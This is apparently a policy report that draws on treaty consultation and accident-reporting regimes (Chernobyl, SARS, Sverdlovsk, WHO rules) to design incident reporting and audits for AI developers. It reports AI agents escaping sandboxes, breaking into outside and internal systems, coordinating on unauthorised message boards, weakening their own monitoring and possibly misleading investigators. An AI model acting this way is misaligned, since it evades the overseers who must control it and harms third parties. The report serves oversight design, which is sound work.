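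In January 2007 China destroyed a satellite in a weapons test, a very clear case of potential interference. *The Anti-Satellite Threat* (Babin, Gensler and Hathaway, 2025) reports that the test produced more than two million pieces of debris. About 2,500 of the pieces were larger than ten centimetres, and anything larger than a centimetre can damage or destroy a spacecraft.

China claimed to have alerted the United States, Japan and others beforehand, but it did not formally consult them. Japan asked China to confirm the test only after it had happened, too late to invoke a clause that covers planned activities. In *The Paradox of Article IX and National Security Space Activities*, Listner thinks Western intelligence agencies probably knew that the test was coming, yet no government invoked the clause. Nobody invoked it in 2008 either, when the United States announced well in advance that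 it would shoot down one of its own satellites. India tested a weapon in 2019 and Russia in 2021, again without formal consultation.

Listner gives a convincing explanation for the silence. Consulting about a military test reveals something about the weapon, and requesting consultation may reveal how a state learned of the test. A state that makes a request also gives its rivals a precedent for asking about its own tests. Listner also suggests that decades of silence may have created an unwritten legal exception for national security. This argument is much weaker, because states may have just found the clause inconvenient, and his best evidence that they believed such an exception existed in law is an interview with a retired Russian general.

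If Developer A had to consult only when it judged that an experiment might harm others, it would face a similar temptation to decide that the risk was too small to mention. Developer B would know too little to object, and if it did know enough, it might not want to explain how it knew.

### Ukraine in 2014

In the Budapest Memorandum, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory. Paragraph 6 of the text, in the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances* (1994), says the four countries "will consult in the event a situation arises which raises a question" about those promises. It sets no deadline and names no body to host the talks.

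When Russian forces moved to seize Crimea in early 2014, Ukraine called for consultations under the memorandum. The American, British and Ukrainian ministers met in Paris on 5 March. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was in Paris but did not attend. According to Brookings' *Honoring Neither the Letter Nor the Law*, Russian officials argued that they had not signed the memorandum with the current government in Kyiv. The article rightly rejects this excuse, because the agreement is between countries and still applies when their governments change.

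The other three could do little more than record his absence. In the UK government's *Joint statement by Foreign Ministers of UK, US and Ukraine* (2014), they expressed deep regret and called on Russia to talk to Ukraine. It was also unclear whether they could accuse Russia of breaking a legal duty. In *The Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994*, Grant (2014) examines whether the memorandum created legal obligations or was only a political declaration.

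*Lavrov and Kerry Fail to Reach Agreement on Ukraine* (Kravtsova, 2014) reports that Lavrov did meet his American and British counterparts in London nine days later. They reached no agreement, and Crimea's disputed referendum on joining Russia was two days away. Lavrov's presence in Paris would therefore probably have made little difference. Russia had acted deliberately in Crimea and had not misunderstood anyone's intentions.

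### NATO's Article 4

NATO's members have agreed that they will consult whenever, "in the opinion of any of them", a member's territory, independence or security is threatened. A single member can therefore start a discussion, and they can meet quickly because they all keep permanent delegations in Brussels.

NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4* (2025) lists nine invocations of the article since 1949, five of them by Türkiye. Several led to practical help. NATO agreed on defensive measures for Türkiye in 2003, during the Iraq crisis, and on Patriot air defence missiles in 2012, after Syrian shells killed five Turkish civilians. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, allies strengthened their defences in eastern Europe, according to the Belfer Center's *NATO's Article 5 Explained*. Some of this would surely have happened without Article 4, particularly in 2022.

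The meetings have had less influence on the countries whose actions prompted them. In September 2025, after Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace, the allies said such violations "must stop." By August 2026 they were meeting again about violations in Poland and Romania. Grosswald's *NATO Calls the Poland and Romania Airspace Violations* (2026) notes that nobody invoked Article 4 that time and that the statement did not demand an end to the violations.

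NATO also shows the limits of consulting before acting. In 1954 US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles supported closer consultation but warned that in a sudden emergency it was "more important to take action than to discuss". He had a point, and A's engineer should close the hole in her sandbox without waiting for a meeting. But a government or laboratory that preferred not to consult at all could use the same argument as an excuse.

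### Which explanations hold up?

Technical counterparts from the navies held fixed meetings, largely in private. Each navy could see for itself what the other side did, and both wanted to avoid accidents. All of these conditions may have helped, but the other cases suggest that they had different effects.

Fixed meetings help most with attendance. An American official who wanted to avoid the Soviets in 1980 had to justify cancelling a scheduled meeting, while a government that wanted to consult China in 2007 would have had to justify requesting one. But meeting regularly doesn't guarantee results. The ABM commission had held 52 sessions by June 1996, about two a year (Federation of American Scientists, *Standing Consultative Commission Session Ends*, 1996), and the radar dispute still took six years.

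Technical experts are good at finding solutions when their leaders want one. In the 2000s Russia put several warheads on a missile that START allowed to carry only one, and declared it a new type. The two missiles looked the same, so experts agreed that Russia would attach a red-painted box to the new one's container. Podvig and Woolf think this worked because the United States had decided not to press the issue. The same two countries failed to save the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The United States raised its suspicions about a Russian cruise missile in 2013, but the treaty's technical commission did not formally meet about it until late 2016. The United States never showed Russia its full evidence, Russia denied any violation, and the treaty ended in 2019.

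Privacy makes it easier for states to admit a mistake or change a practice without losing face, but it can't make them willing to settle. The BWC meeting Russia called in 2022 was held in private, with no broadcast or summary records, and still didn't resolve the dispute.

The best explanation for why some meetings established the facts and others did not is whether states could observe the events independently. Satellites could see the radar, and each navy could watch the other's ships, but nobody outside the American plane could say what it had sprayed. Being able to see a violation did not prevent it, however. Everyone could track China's debris, and Russia's seizure of Crimea was widely known.

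States changed their conduct mainly when both sides wanted something that the dispute put at risk. This explanation can become circular if the only evidence for the shared interest is that the talks worked. For the navies, there is earlier evidence: the Soviet Union accepted an American invitation to discuss naval incidents in 1970, two years before there was any agreement. In the radar dispute, both sides wanted to keep the larger arms control talks alive. Russia had no comparable reason to give way over Crimea.

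### The consultations nobody hears about

These cases may make consultation look worse than it is. Newspapers and archives record an argument over Crimea or a secret radar, but two officers who agree to change a flight pattern leave almost no trace. The ABM commission's American head gave the US Senate (1979) a public statement and a classified one, and the published transcript marks the description of the classified one as deleted. The 1997 BWC consultation produced a substantive report that its participants never published, according to Think Global Health. China and the United States also agreed to keep the details between themselves when they set up a similar naval forum in 1998, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Safety at Sea, Information Warfare, and Other Hindrances*.

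Podvig and Woolf say the American and Soviet commissions resolved numerous technical issues, so some consultations certainly succeeded quietly. But secrecy also hides meetings that achieved nothing. Outsiders can't work out a success rate from famous disputes or from praise by the officials who ran the talks. Silence around the Outer Space Treaty is also ambiguous, since governments may have raised concerns informally without mentioning Article IX.

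### A consultation clause for AI developers

Like the two navies, AI laboratories have a shared interest in preventing incidents, since none of them wants its agents to break into a stranger's computers. Their engineers also understand one another's problems. But B can't watch A's sandbox the way one ship watches another. If B suspected that A had hidden an agent's escape, its complaint would look more like Cuba's, because A would hold most of the evidence.

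Since B can't ask about an escape it hasn't heard of, notification has to come first, and the meeting can then deal with what a short notice leaves out. An invented clause for a group of developers might read:

> The members' containment engineers will meet on the first Tuesday of every month. A member whose agent leaves its authorised environment will tell the others within 24 hours of finding out, and the engineers will hold an extra meeting within three working days. That member will preserve its logs from the week before the event onwards, and will show the relevant parts to an independent investigator if another member disputes its account. Every month the group will publish who attended, how many incidents members raised and how many remain open.

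Under this clause, B would hear of A's escape by the evening of Friday 4 December and could question A's engineer by Tuesday 8 December. With only the regular meeting, B would have had to wait until 5 January. The meeting would still be worth having, because B's engineers could routinely mention something odd there without accusing anyone. The group could also use the meeting to revise its rules, as the navies did in 1973.

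The requirement to keep logs addresses the difficulty Cuba faced when ten months passed between the flight and the meeting. With an investigator, A would not have to show a rival everything, and the members would have someone to consult if they could not agree. A short public record would keep the details private while letting outsiders see whether a member had stopped attending.

A could still break the clause by keeping quiet, or attend every meeting and change nothing. The other members would need a way to penalise this, for instance by no longer sharing their own warnings with A. The clause should also state that attendance does not fulfil the duty, and that members must answer each other's questions and report what they have fixed.

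## Do states report accidents when a treaty requires it?

Governments often report dangerous events when international rules require it, but they have tended to be late, evasive or silent about accidents that embarrassed them. In most of the famous cases, someone outside the government raised the alarm first. The government then sometimes admitted the accident within a day and sometimes admitted nothing for years. Nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks and biological weapons each have their own reporting rules, and states wrote the nuclear and disease rules largely in response to failures.

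### Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on Saturday 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. On Monday morning, a worker with contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Swedes ruled out a leak at Forsmark, and the wind direction suggested that the radiation came from the Soviet Union. Officials in Moscow at first told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident. At nine that evening, about 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences.

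The statement was late and did not indicate the scale of the accident. Soviet scientists gave a much fuller account that August to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, but they still put most of the blame on the plant's operators and played down faults in the reactor's design.

Soviet secrecy had already hurt the Soviet Union's own operators. In 1975 an accident at a reactor of the same type near Leningrad damaged its fuel and revealed some of the same weaknesses. The authorities kept the accident secret, and staff at Chernobyl seem to have learned little or nothing from it. Like laboratory B, they were running equipment with a fault that somebody else had already found.

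### The nuclear notification convention

No general treaty had obliged the Soviet Union to tell anyone about the Chernobyl explosion. Governments adopted such a treaty on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, and it took effect a month later. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* page lists 136 parties, four of which are international organisations.

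The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986; text from the Centre for International Law) requires a state to report an accident when it releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The state must notify the IAEA and the countries at risk "forthwith", then promptly add what it knows about the cause, the substances released, the weather and its own protective measures. If an affected country asks for more information or for consultations, the state must respond promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable.

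The IAEA must pass the notice on "forthwith" to the treaty's members and other countries at risk. California's SB 53 and the EU's rules have no equivalent duty to warn other developers. Every member of the treaty must also keep a contact point available around the clock. With such a contact point, OpenAI would not have had to email a public mailbox about the Medicare breach.

The weak part is the trigger for the duty to notify, because the convention doesn't define "radiological safety significance" and the state that had the accident judges first whether a release meets that test. If it decides that the release will not matter abroad, it "may" notify others but doesn't have to. Nobody has the power to inspect the site and check. A dispute that negotiation can't settle within a year can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of both when it joins.

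The duty to report also depends on whether radiation might cross a border, not on what other operators could learn from the accident. If the effects stay within one country, the convention gives the owner of an identical reactor elsewhere no right to a warning, and that owner relies mostly on the nuclear operators' own institutes for one. Under a similar rule for AI, B would hear of A's escape only if A judged its agents' requests to outside computers significant, in which case the central body would pass A's notice to every member.

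### A radioactive cloud that nobody claimed

Scientists in Austria reported unusual radiation on 3 October 2017, and German and French researchers reported similar findings at about the same time, according to the environmental organisation Bellona (2019). The cause was ruthenium-106, which forms in nuclear fuel. The amounts in the air over Europe were too small to endanger anyone there, but they implied a large release somewhere.

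On 7 October the IAEA asked 43 countries for measurements of ruthenium-106 and possible sources. Two days later, regional authorities in Russia's southern Urals ruled out a release there. On 21 November Russia's weather service acknowledged that it had measured ruthenium-106 in that region in late September. The next day the state nuclear corporation, Rosatom, said that the ruthenium had not come from any of its facilities and that none of them had had an incident in September or October. World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release* quotes a later Rosatom statement that there had been "no reportable events". This is a narrower claim, because an accident can happen without being reportable.

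In July 2019, about 70 experts who had pooled data from 176 measuring stations in 29 countries named Mayak, a Rosatom plant in the southern Urals, as the most likely source of the 2017 ruthenium plume, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Many of Europe's monitoring laboratories already exchanged results through an informal network called the Ring of Five. European countries had built up their monitoring partly because of Chernobyl, according to Big Think. The researchers could also test whether the ruthenium came from a satellite with a radioactive battery that had burned up. That would have left more ruthenium at high altitude, but they found the opposite, according to Science News' *How a 2017 radioactive plume may be tied to Russia*.

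Mayak had been preparing a powerful radioactive source for a European neutrino experiment, and some physicists suspect that this work went wrong. According to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia*, the experimenters cancelled the project a few months later because the plant couldn't meet the specification. The timing fits the physicists' suspicion but doesn't prove it. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020) compared the ruthenium in air filters from before, during and after the release, and found it consistent with civilian nuclear work.

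Rosatom replied that the Russian regulator and an independent international inquiry had inspected Mayak in 2017 and found nothing to suggest a release. There is reason to be cautious about such denials, because a tank of nuclear waste exploded at Mayak in 1957 and the Soviet government admitted it only in 1989.

Even if Mayak was the source, Russia may not have broken the convention by staying silent, because it could argue that such low levels had no safety significance for another state. The main harm was that others learned less from the leak. The researchers told Bellona that the delay in identifying the source had deprived them of evidence that could have helped prevent similar leaks. Other plants that process nuclear fuel still have no official account of what to avoid.

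### SARS and the new health rules

The disease later named SARS appeared in Guangdong, China, in November 2002. China first reported it to the World Health Organization (WHO) almost three months later, on 11 February 2003. The day before, someone had posted on ProMED, an email network for disease news, to ask about rumours of the outbreak. China had broken no international reporting rule, because the health regulations at the time required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

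China initially reported only some of Beijing's SARS cases in spring 2003. In early April the government acknowledged about a dozen cases in the city. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, then told journalists that one hospital alone had about 60. On 20 April officials raised the city's confirmed total from 37 to 339, and the health minister and the mayor lost their posts.

WHO's members rewrote the International Health Regulations in 2005, and the new version took effect in 2007. Instead of a short list of diseases, it gives governments a decision instrument with four questions:

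- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

WHO's *Reporting events* explains that a country must notify WHO within 24 hours if it answers yes to two of the questions. A few diseases, including SARS, smallpox and any new subtype of human influenza, must always be reported. This combination is a good compromise between a list, which misses anything new, and a general test, which leaves room for argument. An AI rule could likewise require a report whenever an agent enters a stranger's computer, and use a few questions to decide which other incidents must be reported.

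The 24 hours for notifying WHO start when the country has assessed the event, which may be well after doctors first see it. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, officials also need approval from the health ministry before they notify WHO. Under the Regulations, countries should be able to assess urgent events within 48 hours, but a government that wanted more time could keep saying its assessment was unfinished.

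### When WHO hears from somebody else

WHO can use information from newspapers, doctors, websites or other governments, but it must first ask the country concerned to verify the report. Under Article 10, the country then has 24 hours to send at least an acknowledgement and whatever information it has about the event. The 24 hours start when WHO asks, so the government can't delay the deadline by declining to assess the event.

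If the country refuses WHO's offer of help and the danger is great enough, WHO can tell other countries what it knows. WHO can keep a source's name confidential when there is good reason, which protects people like Jiang. A country that finds evidence of a risk abroad, such as an infected traveller, must also inform WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable.

The Regulations favour governments that report. WHO generally can't circulate information from a country's own notification until certain conditions are met, such as international spread of the disease. That restriction doesn't apply to what WHO learns from a newspaper. WHO should also send countries information that could help them prevent "similar incidents", a provision that would suit B well.

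States amended the Regulations in 2024. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) set 19 September 2025 as the date the amendments would take effect for most countries. The amendments kept both 24-hour deadlines. They changed "may" to "should" in two useful places, so WHO should now warn other countries when a government refuses help in a serious case, and governments should keep WHO informed of events that fall below the threshold. They also created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee that helps countries carry out the rules but can't punish anyone. Eleven states, including the United States, Germany and Brazil, rejected the amendments, some only until their parliaments could vote.

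### How quickly do governments answer?

WHO (2020) published these figures for 2019, which let us compare what governments reported with what others noticed first. "Confirmed" events are those WHO classed as substantiated.

| 2019 | Americas | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed events | 80 | 37 |
| WHO first heard from the government | 44 (55%) | 21 (57%) |
| WHO first heard another way | 36 (45%) | 16 (43%) |
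| Requests for verification | 47 | 17 |
| Answered within 24 hours | 20 (43%) | 15 (88%) |
| Answered after 24 to 48 hours | 3 | 0 |
| Answered after more than 48 hours | 22 | 2 |
| Never answered | 2 | 0 |

If WHO had waited for governments, it would have learned of the second group of events, more than four in ten, later or not at all. Governments weren't necessarily concealing these events, because a newspaper can be quicker than a ministry. Africa's figures are harder to interpret because WHO's own country offices pass on most reports there.

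Governments answered WHO late far more often than they failed to answer. Of the 6,859 events that WHO recorded worldwide from 2001 to 2019, it classed 341, or 5%, as unverifiable because the government supplied no information. Asking also cleared many countries of suspicion, as WHO classed nearly a quarter of the events as no outbreak or no international risk.

Performance has not obviously improved since. In 2025, governments answered 61% of WHO's 255 requests within 24 hours (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO’s Work in Health Emergencies*). WHO didn't explain what happened to the other 100 or so, and Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, asked it for the reasons at the World Health Assembly in May 2026. WHO concluded in its 2019 report that there was no effective way to enforce the Regulations.

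Noticing an outbreak and telling others about it are separate problems. In 2009, outbreaks went unnoticed for 13.5 days on average, and the public heard of them 19 days after they began. In Africa, the time to detect an outbreak fell between 2017 and 2019, but the time to report it rose. Better monitoring alone would therefore not make AI developers report faster.

### The start of Covid-19

*The WHO Disease Outbreak News during the Covid-19 pandemic* (Weets, Carlson and colleagues, 2024) describes how the first news of the outbreak spread. ProMED carried a report of unexplained pneumonia on 30 December 2019. WHO's office in China learned of the cases the next day from a public notice by health officials in Wuhan, and WHO published its first report on 5 January 2020.

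WHO had asked China for verification on 1 January, and China replied on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline. China then shared only part of its information. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January, but the genome became public only on 11 January, when a team in Shanghai released it through an Australian colleague without official permission. Officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

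The first known patients fell ill in December, so the world still heard about the outbreak within about a month, compared with three months for SARS in 2003. The new rules may have helped, but so did faster sequencing and the internet. It is also hard to show that China broke the main duty to notify, because outsiders don't know when its officials completed their assessment. The late reply to WHO is a much clearer breach.

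### Declarations about biological weapons

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year, and in 1991 they agreed to include more. By 15 April, each is supposed to declare its high-security laboratories, its biological defence research, its vaccine factories, any past weapons programmes and any unusual outbreaks of disease. Members made this political commitment at the convention's review conferences, and it isn't in the treaty text.

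Fewer than 20 states took part in 1987, the first year. The number rose to about 70 a year by the early 2010s and about 80 by 2018, and passed 100 around 2023. The convention has nearly 190 members, so in most years the majority sent nothing. Many declarations also arrive late.

Because the declarations are annual, anyone can see which ones are missing. A small support unit in Geneva collects and circulates them but has no authority to verify them, and nobody else does so. The Soviet Union took part from the first year, so a count of participation would have ranked it among the most open members, yet its declarations did not reveal the enormous secret weapons programme it was running.

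### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. The government blamed contaminated meat. No rule then specifically required the government to report the outbreak, but it had a strong reason to lie, because the truth would have exposed work on weapons banned by the Biological Weapons Convention.

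Russian émigré newspapers reported the outbreak within months, and in March 1980 the United States questioned the Soviet Union about it under the convention's consultation clause. Soviet officials continued to blame tainted meat. In 1988 they presented this explanation to scientists in the United States, some of whom found it plausible. Tainted meat can cause anthrax, and no foreigner could examine the victims or the laboratory.

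Russian president Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the accident, acknowledged in 1992 that the military had been responsible. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples showing that victims had inhaled the spores. Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues then interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and livestock had died further along the same line. The full explanation appeared in 1994, 15 years after the accident.

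Developer A could face a milder version of this problem. If reporting an escape would also reveal that A had broken a safety law, A could not report the smaller offence without confessing to the larger one. A safe harbour that covered only the escape would not help much.

### Does detection matter more than the duty?

Some people conclude that states disclose accidents because outsiders can detect them, and that a legal duty adds little. The cases support part of this conclusion.

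| Case | Duty to report | What the state did | Who revealed it | Time from outside alarm to an official account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | None specific | Gave a false cause | Émigrés, then local and foreign scientists | About 12 years |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | No general treaty | Late, then partial | Swedish nuclear plant | Same day |
| SARS in Guangdong, 2003 | None | Late | Online query | One day |
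| SARS in Beijing, 2003 | None | Partial | Retired surgeon | Under three weeks |
| Ruthenium, 2017 | Arguable | No state accepted responsibility | European monitoring stations | None so far |
| Covid-19, 2019–2020 | 24 hours from assessment | Late reply, then partial | Local notice, ProMED, Shanghai scientists | About four days |
| Omicron variant, 2021 | 24 hours from assessment | Prompt | Scientists in southern Africa | Not needed |

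In the first six cases, pressure or evidence from outside the national government came before a full official account. These cases are famous, though, and the table can't include an accident that a government hid completely. OpenAI's German wiki fits the same pattern as Chernobyl, since the company acknowledged it one day after Reuters first reported it.

Detection alone did not lead to an admission at Sverdlovsk or in the ruthenium case. After Chernobyl, the Soviet government had almost nothing to gain from further denial, because the fallout could only have come from a damaged reactor, other countries needed to protect their people, and the reactor was still burning. The ruthenium was harmless by the time it reached most countries, so few governments had a reason to keep pressing Russia. At Sverdlovsk, the evidence was inside the country and there was a plausible alternative explanation.

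A reporting rule can still help governments that intend to be honest. It settles in advance whom to call, what to tell them and how soon, and an official can point to it when a minister would prefer to wait. Some evidence supports this. Governments in the Americas were the first to report a growing share of confirmed health events between 2007, when the revised International Health Regulations took effect, and 2014, although the share then declined. Training and better surveillance may explain part of the rise.

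Weets and colleagues note that Russia and China also continued to report human infections with new types of influenza during the pandemic. These governments are slow to admit embarrassing accidents, but they can follow a clear rule when reporting does them little harm. South Africa followed the rule when it reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and it suffered considerably when other countries banned flights from the region within days. Countries that report honestly may stop if they keep being penalized for it.

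Making failure to report a treaty breach has achieved less. The ruthenium release may not have met the convention's conditions for reporting, and China can dispute when its 24 hours to report began. Even a proven breach of the health rules carries no penalty. A duty to report does give critics a firmer basis for complaint than the Swedes had in 1986, which may matter to a government or company that cares about its reputation.

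A duty to report works best when combined with outside detection, as in WHO's verification rule. Under a similar rule, if the owner of an outside computer noticed strange traffic from A and told a regulator, the regulator would ask A about it, and A would have 24 hours to answer. A could no longer say that it was still deciding whether the escape counted as an incident. A false answer would also be far riskier than silence had been, because A wouldn't know what other evidence the regulator had. The rule wouldn't help with an escape that touched nobody else's computers.

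## How could anyone check that a developer has shared what it should?

To check a developer's incident reporting, an outsider has to establish whether the developer detected the event, correctly classified it as one it had to report, and sent the report to the right people in time. A failure at any step leaves the same gap in the regulator's file. Outsiders could check the last two steps fairly well if the developer let them read its internal records, but an undetected event may have left few records. As of 5 December 2026, there is no public evidence that any AI developer has asked an outsider to check whether its incident reports are complete.

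Suppose laboratory A never reports its escape. If nobody read the weekend's logs, the laboratory failed to detect the escape. If the engineer reported it to her manager, who filed it as a harmless configuration error, the laboratory misclassified it. If the manager understood what had happened but the lawyers withheld the notice, the laboratory failed to pass it on.

| Method | Question it helps answer | Access it needs |
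|---|---|---|
| Sampling or searching logs | Detection | Full logs, and a list of what the developer had noticed |
| Reading incident tickets | Classification, passing on | The internal ticket system and the reports sent |
| Tamper-evident records | None alone, but they protect the evidence | Short codes that reveal almost nothing |
| Evaluators with employee-level access | All three | Logs, tickets, internal messages and staff |
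| Whistleblowers | Classification, passing on | None, but they need legal protection |
| Victims' reports | Passing on, sometimes detection | None, but the victim has to notice |
| Clearinghouse receipts | Passing on | The clearinghouse's list of reports |
| Planted test incidents | All three, for the kind of event staged | Permission to stage an event |

### Tickets and logs

An auditor can start most easily with the developer's incident tickets, the entries engineers make in an internal tracking system when something goes wrong. She can take every ticket that mentions an agent reaching an outside computer, decide independently whether the event met the trigger, and ask for the matching report. If there is no report, the discussion under the ticket may show whether A's staff misjudged the event or someone decided to conceal it.

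Tickets cover only what somebody wrote down. In the American hospital study, an auditor who read only the hospitals' own incident systems would have missed nearly all the events that the hospitals failed to report to the states. Engineers may also write fewer tickets if they know an auditor will read them. The auditor therefore also needs the logs, which computers produce automatically.

Nobody can read all of a large laboratory's logs, but a random sample can be surprisingly informative. Suppose the auditor divides a year's logs into segments, one for each agent run, and 1% of the segments hold an incident that A hasn't reported. Each segment she picks has a 99% chance of being clean. The chance that 300 random segments include at least one unreported incident is:

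1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

So she has about a 95% chance of catching A, and it makes almost no difference whether A has 100,000 segments or ten million.

This assumes that the logs are complete and that she recognises every incident she reads. If A never logged the faulty connection, she won't find it in any sample. If she recognises only half of the incidents she reads, her chance falls to about 78%, and she would need roughly 600 segments to get back to 95%.

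Random sampling also tends to miss rare events. Suppose seven of A's 100,000 runs that year involved the escape. A random sample of 300 runs would include any of the seven only about 2% of the time. If the auditor finds nothing in the sample, she can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the runs contain an incident, but that could still be nearly 1,000 runs. To find a single escape, she should search all the logs for a specific sign, such as any connection to an unlisted address. The random sample is still useful for finding kinds of incident nobody thought to search for.

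### Records that nobody can quietly change

A developer that expects an audit could edit its logs first, but tamper-evident records make such edits detectable. A program computes a hash of each log entry, a short code that changes completely if even one character of the entry changes. Each entry also includes the hash of the entry before it, which links the entries in a chain. Every hour, A sends the latest hash to an outside party such as the clearinghouse. If A deletes the entries for a Saturday in November the following January, the chain will no longer match the hashes it has already sent.

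The outsider holds only the codes, so this reveals almost nothing and needs little storage. A year of hourly codes, at 32 bytes each, takes up less than 300 kilobytes.

The chain shows that nobody changed the records later, but not that they were complete. A could leave a machine out of the logging system. Agents have also sometimes weakened their own monitoring, so the logging should run on machines the agents can't reach. A also has to keep the original logs, since a code is useless without the text it came from. GovAI recommends that regulators specify which data frontier developers must preserve.

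### What METR saw at OpenAI

The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in is the most detailed public example of outsiders reading a developer's records. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August 2026, rather than the two they had planned. They are unusually open about the terms of the inquiry in their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

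| | What the investigators got | What they did not get |
|---|---|---|
| Records | About 1,300 agent transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged | Direct access to OpenAI's systems; they had to ask for data |
| Models | Extensive use of GPT-5.6 Sol | Any use of the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July | Agents' use of unauthorised message boards from May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July |
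| Questions | What the agents did and why, how they worked together, and whether they hid their actions | Whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern, and how good OpenAI's safeguards, own investigation and planned fixes were |
| Publication | Their own conclusions, and a statement on whether the redactions mattered | Non-public information that OpenAI removed, and more than 30 excerpts of raw reasoning |

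Some of these limits were reasonable. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers' access to the unreleased model, and the investigators praised its staff for answering questions during a busy period. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth. But OpenAI chose the dates, and the investigators agreed not to ask whether there had been similar incidents. They could therefore check OpenAI's account of an incident that was already public, but not whether it had reported any others.

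The inquiry did include a good test of completeness on a smaller scale. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler, broader search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

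An auditor could test incident reporting in the same way, by picking 100 connections to unlisted addresses from A's network log and looking for a matching ticket for each. The method works because two separate records describe the same events. At OpenAI, the company supplied both records, so the method would not have revealed an event missing from both.

The investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, including missing a large amount of data for an early chart. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose. An auditor sampling logs of this size would probably rely on AI to recognise incidents, and would then face the same problem.

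According to The Decoder, METR says that a fuller investigation, covering how the misbehaviour arose and whether the planned fixes would work, could take weeks or months. METR has some experience of working with several developers at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they monitored AI use.

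### The promise of employee-level access

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Mint reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. An evaluator with that access could answer all three questions by searching the logs, following a ticket to see what became of it, and asking engineers whether anything unusual had happened recently.

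Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic had not settled the rules on access, reporting and funding when Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* appeared in October. By then, METR was also investigating the cases in which Claude models had escaped from Anthropic's tests.

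AI developers and evaluators have disagreed over what evaluators may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control, although both had publicly promised evaluators independence. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

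OpenAI has made more visible progress. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, it named four assessors.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; pre-approved staff only |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its monitors may have missed | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
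| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publishing of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Studying models' inner workings to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

This is well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors can investigate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is more favorable about the choice of assessors and the value of their work, but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which presumably include its promise to publish incidents.

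Two of the assessors might still come across an unreported incident. METR will look for failures that OpenAI's own monitors missed, but only in one training run. Apollo will test the claim that no model has tried to subvert its controls during internal use.

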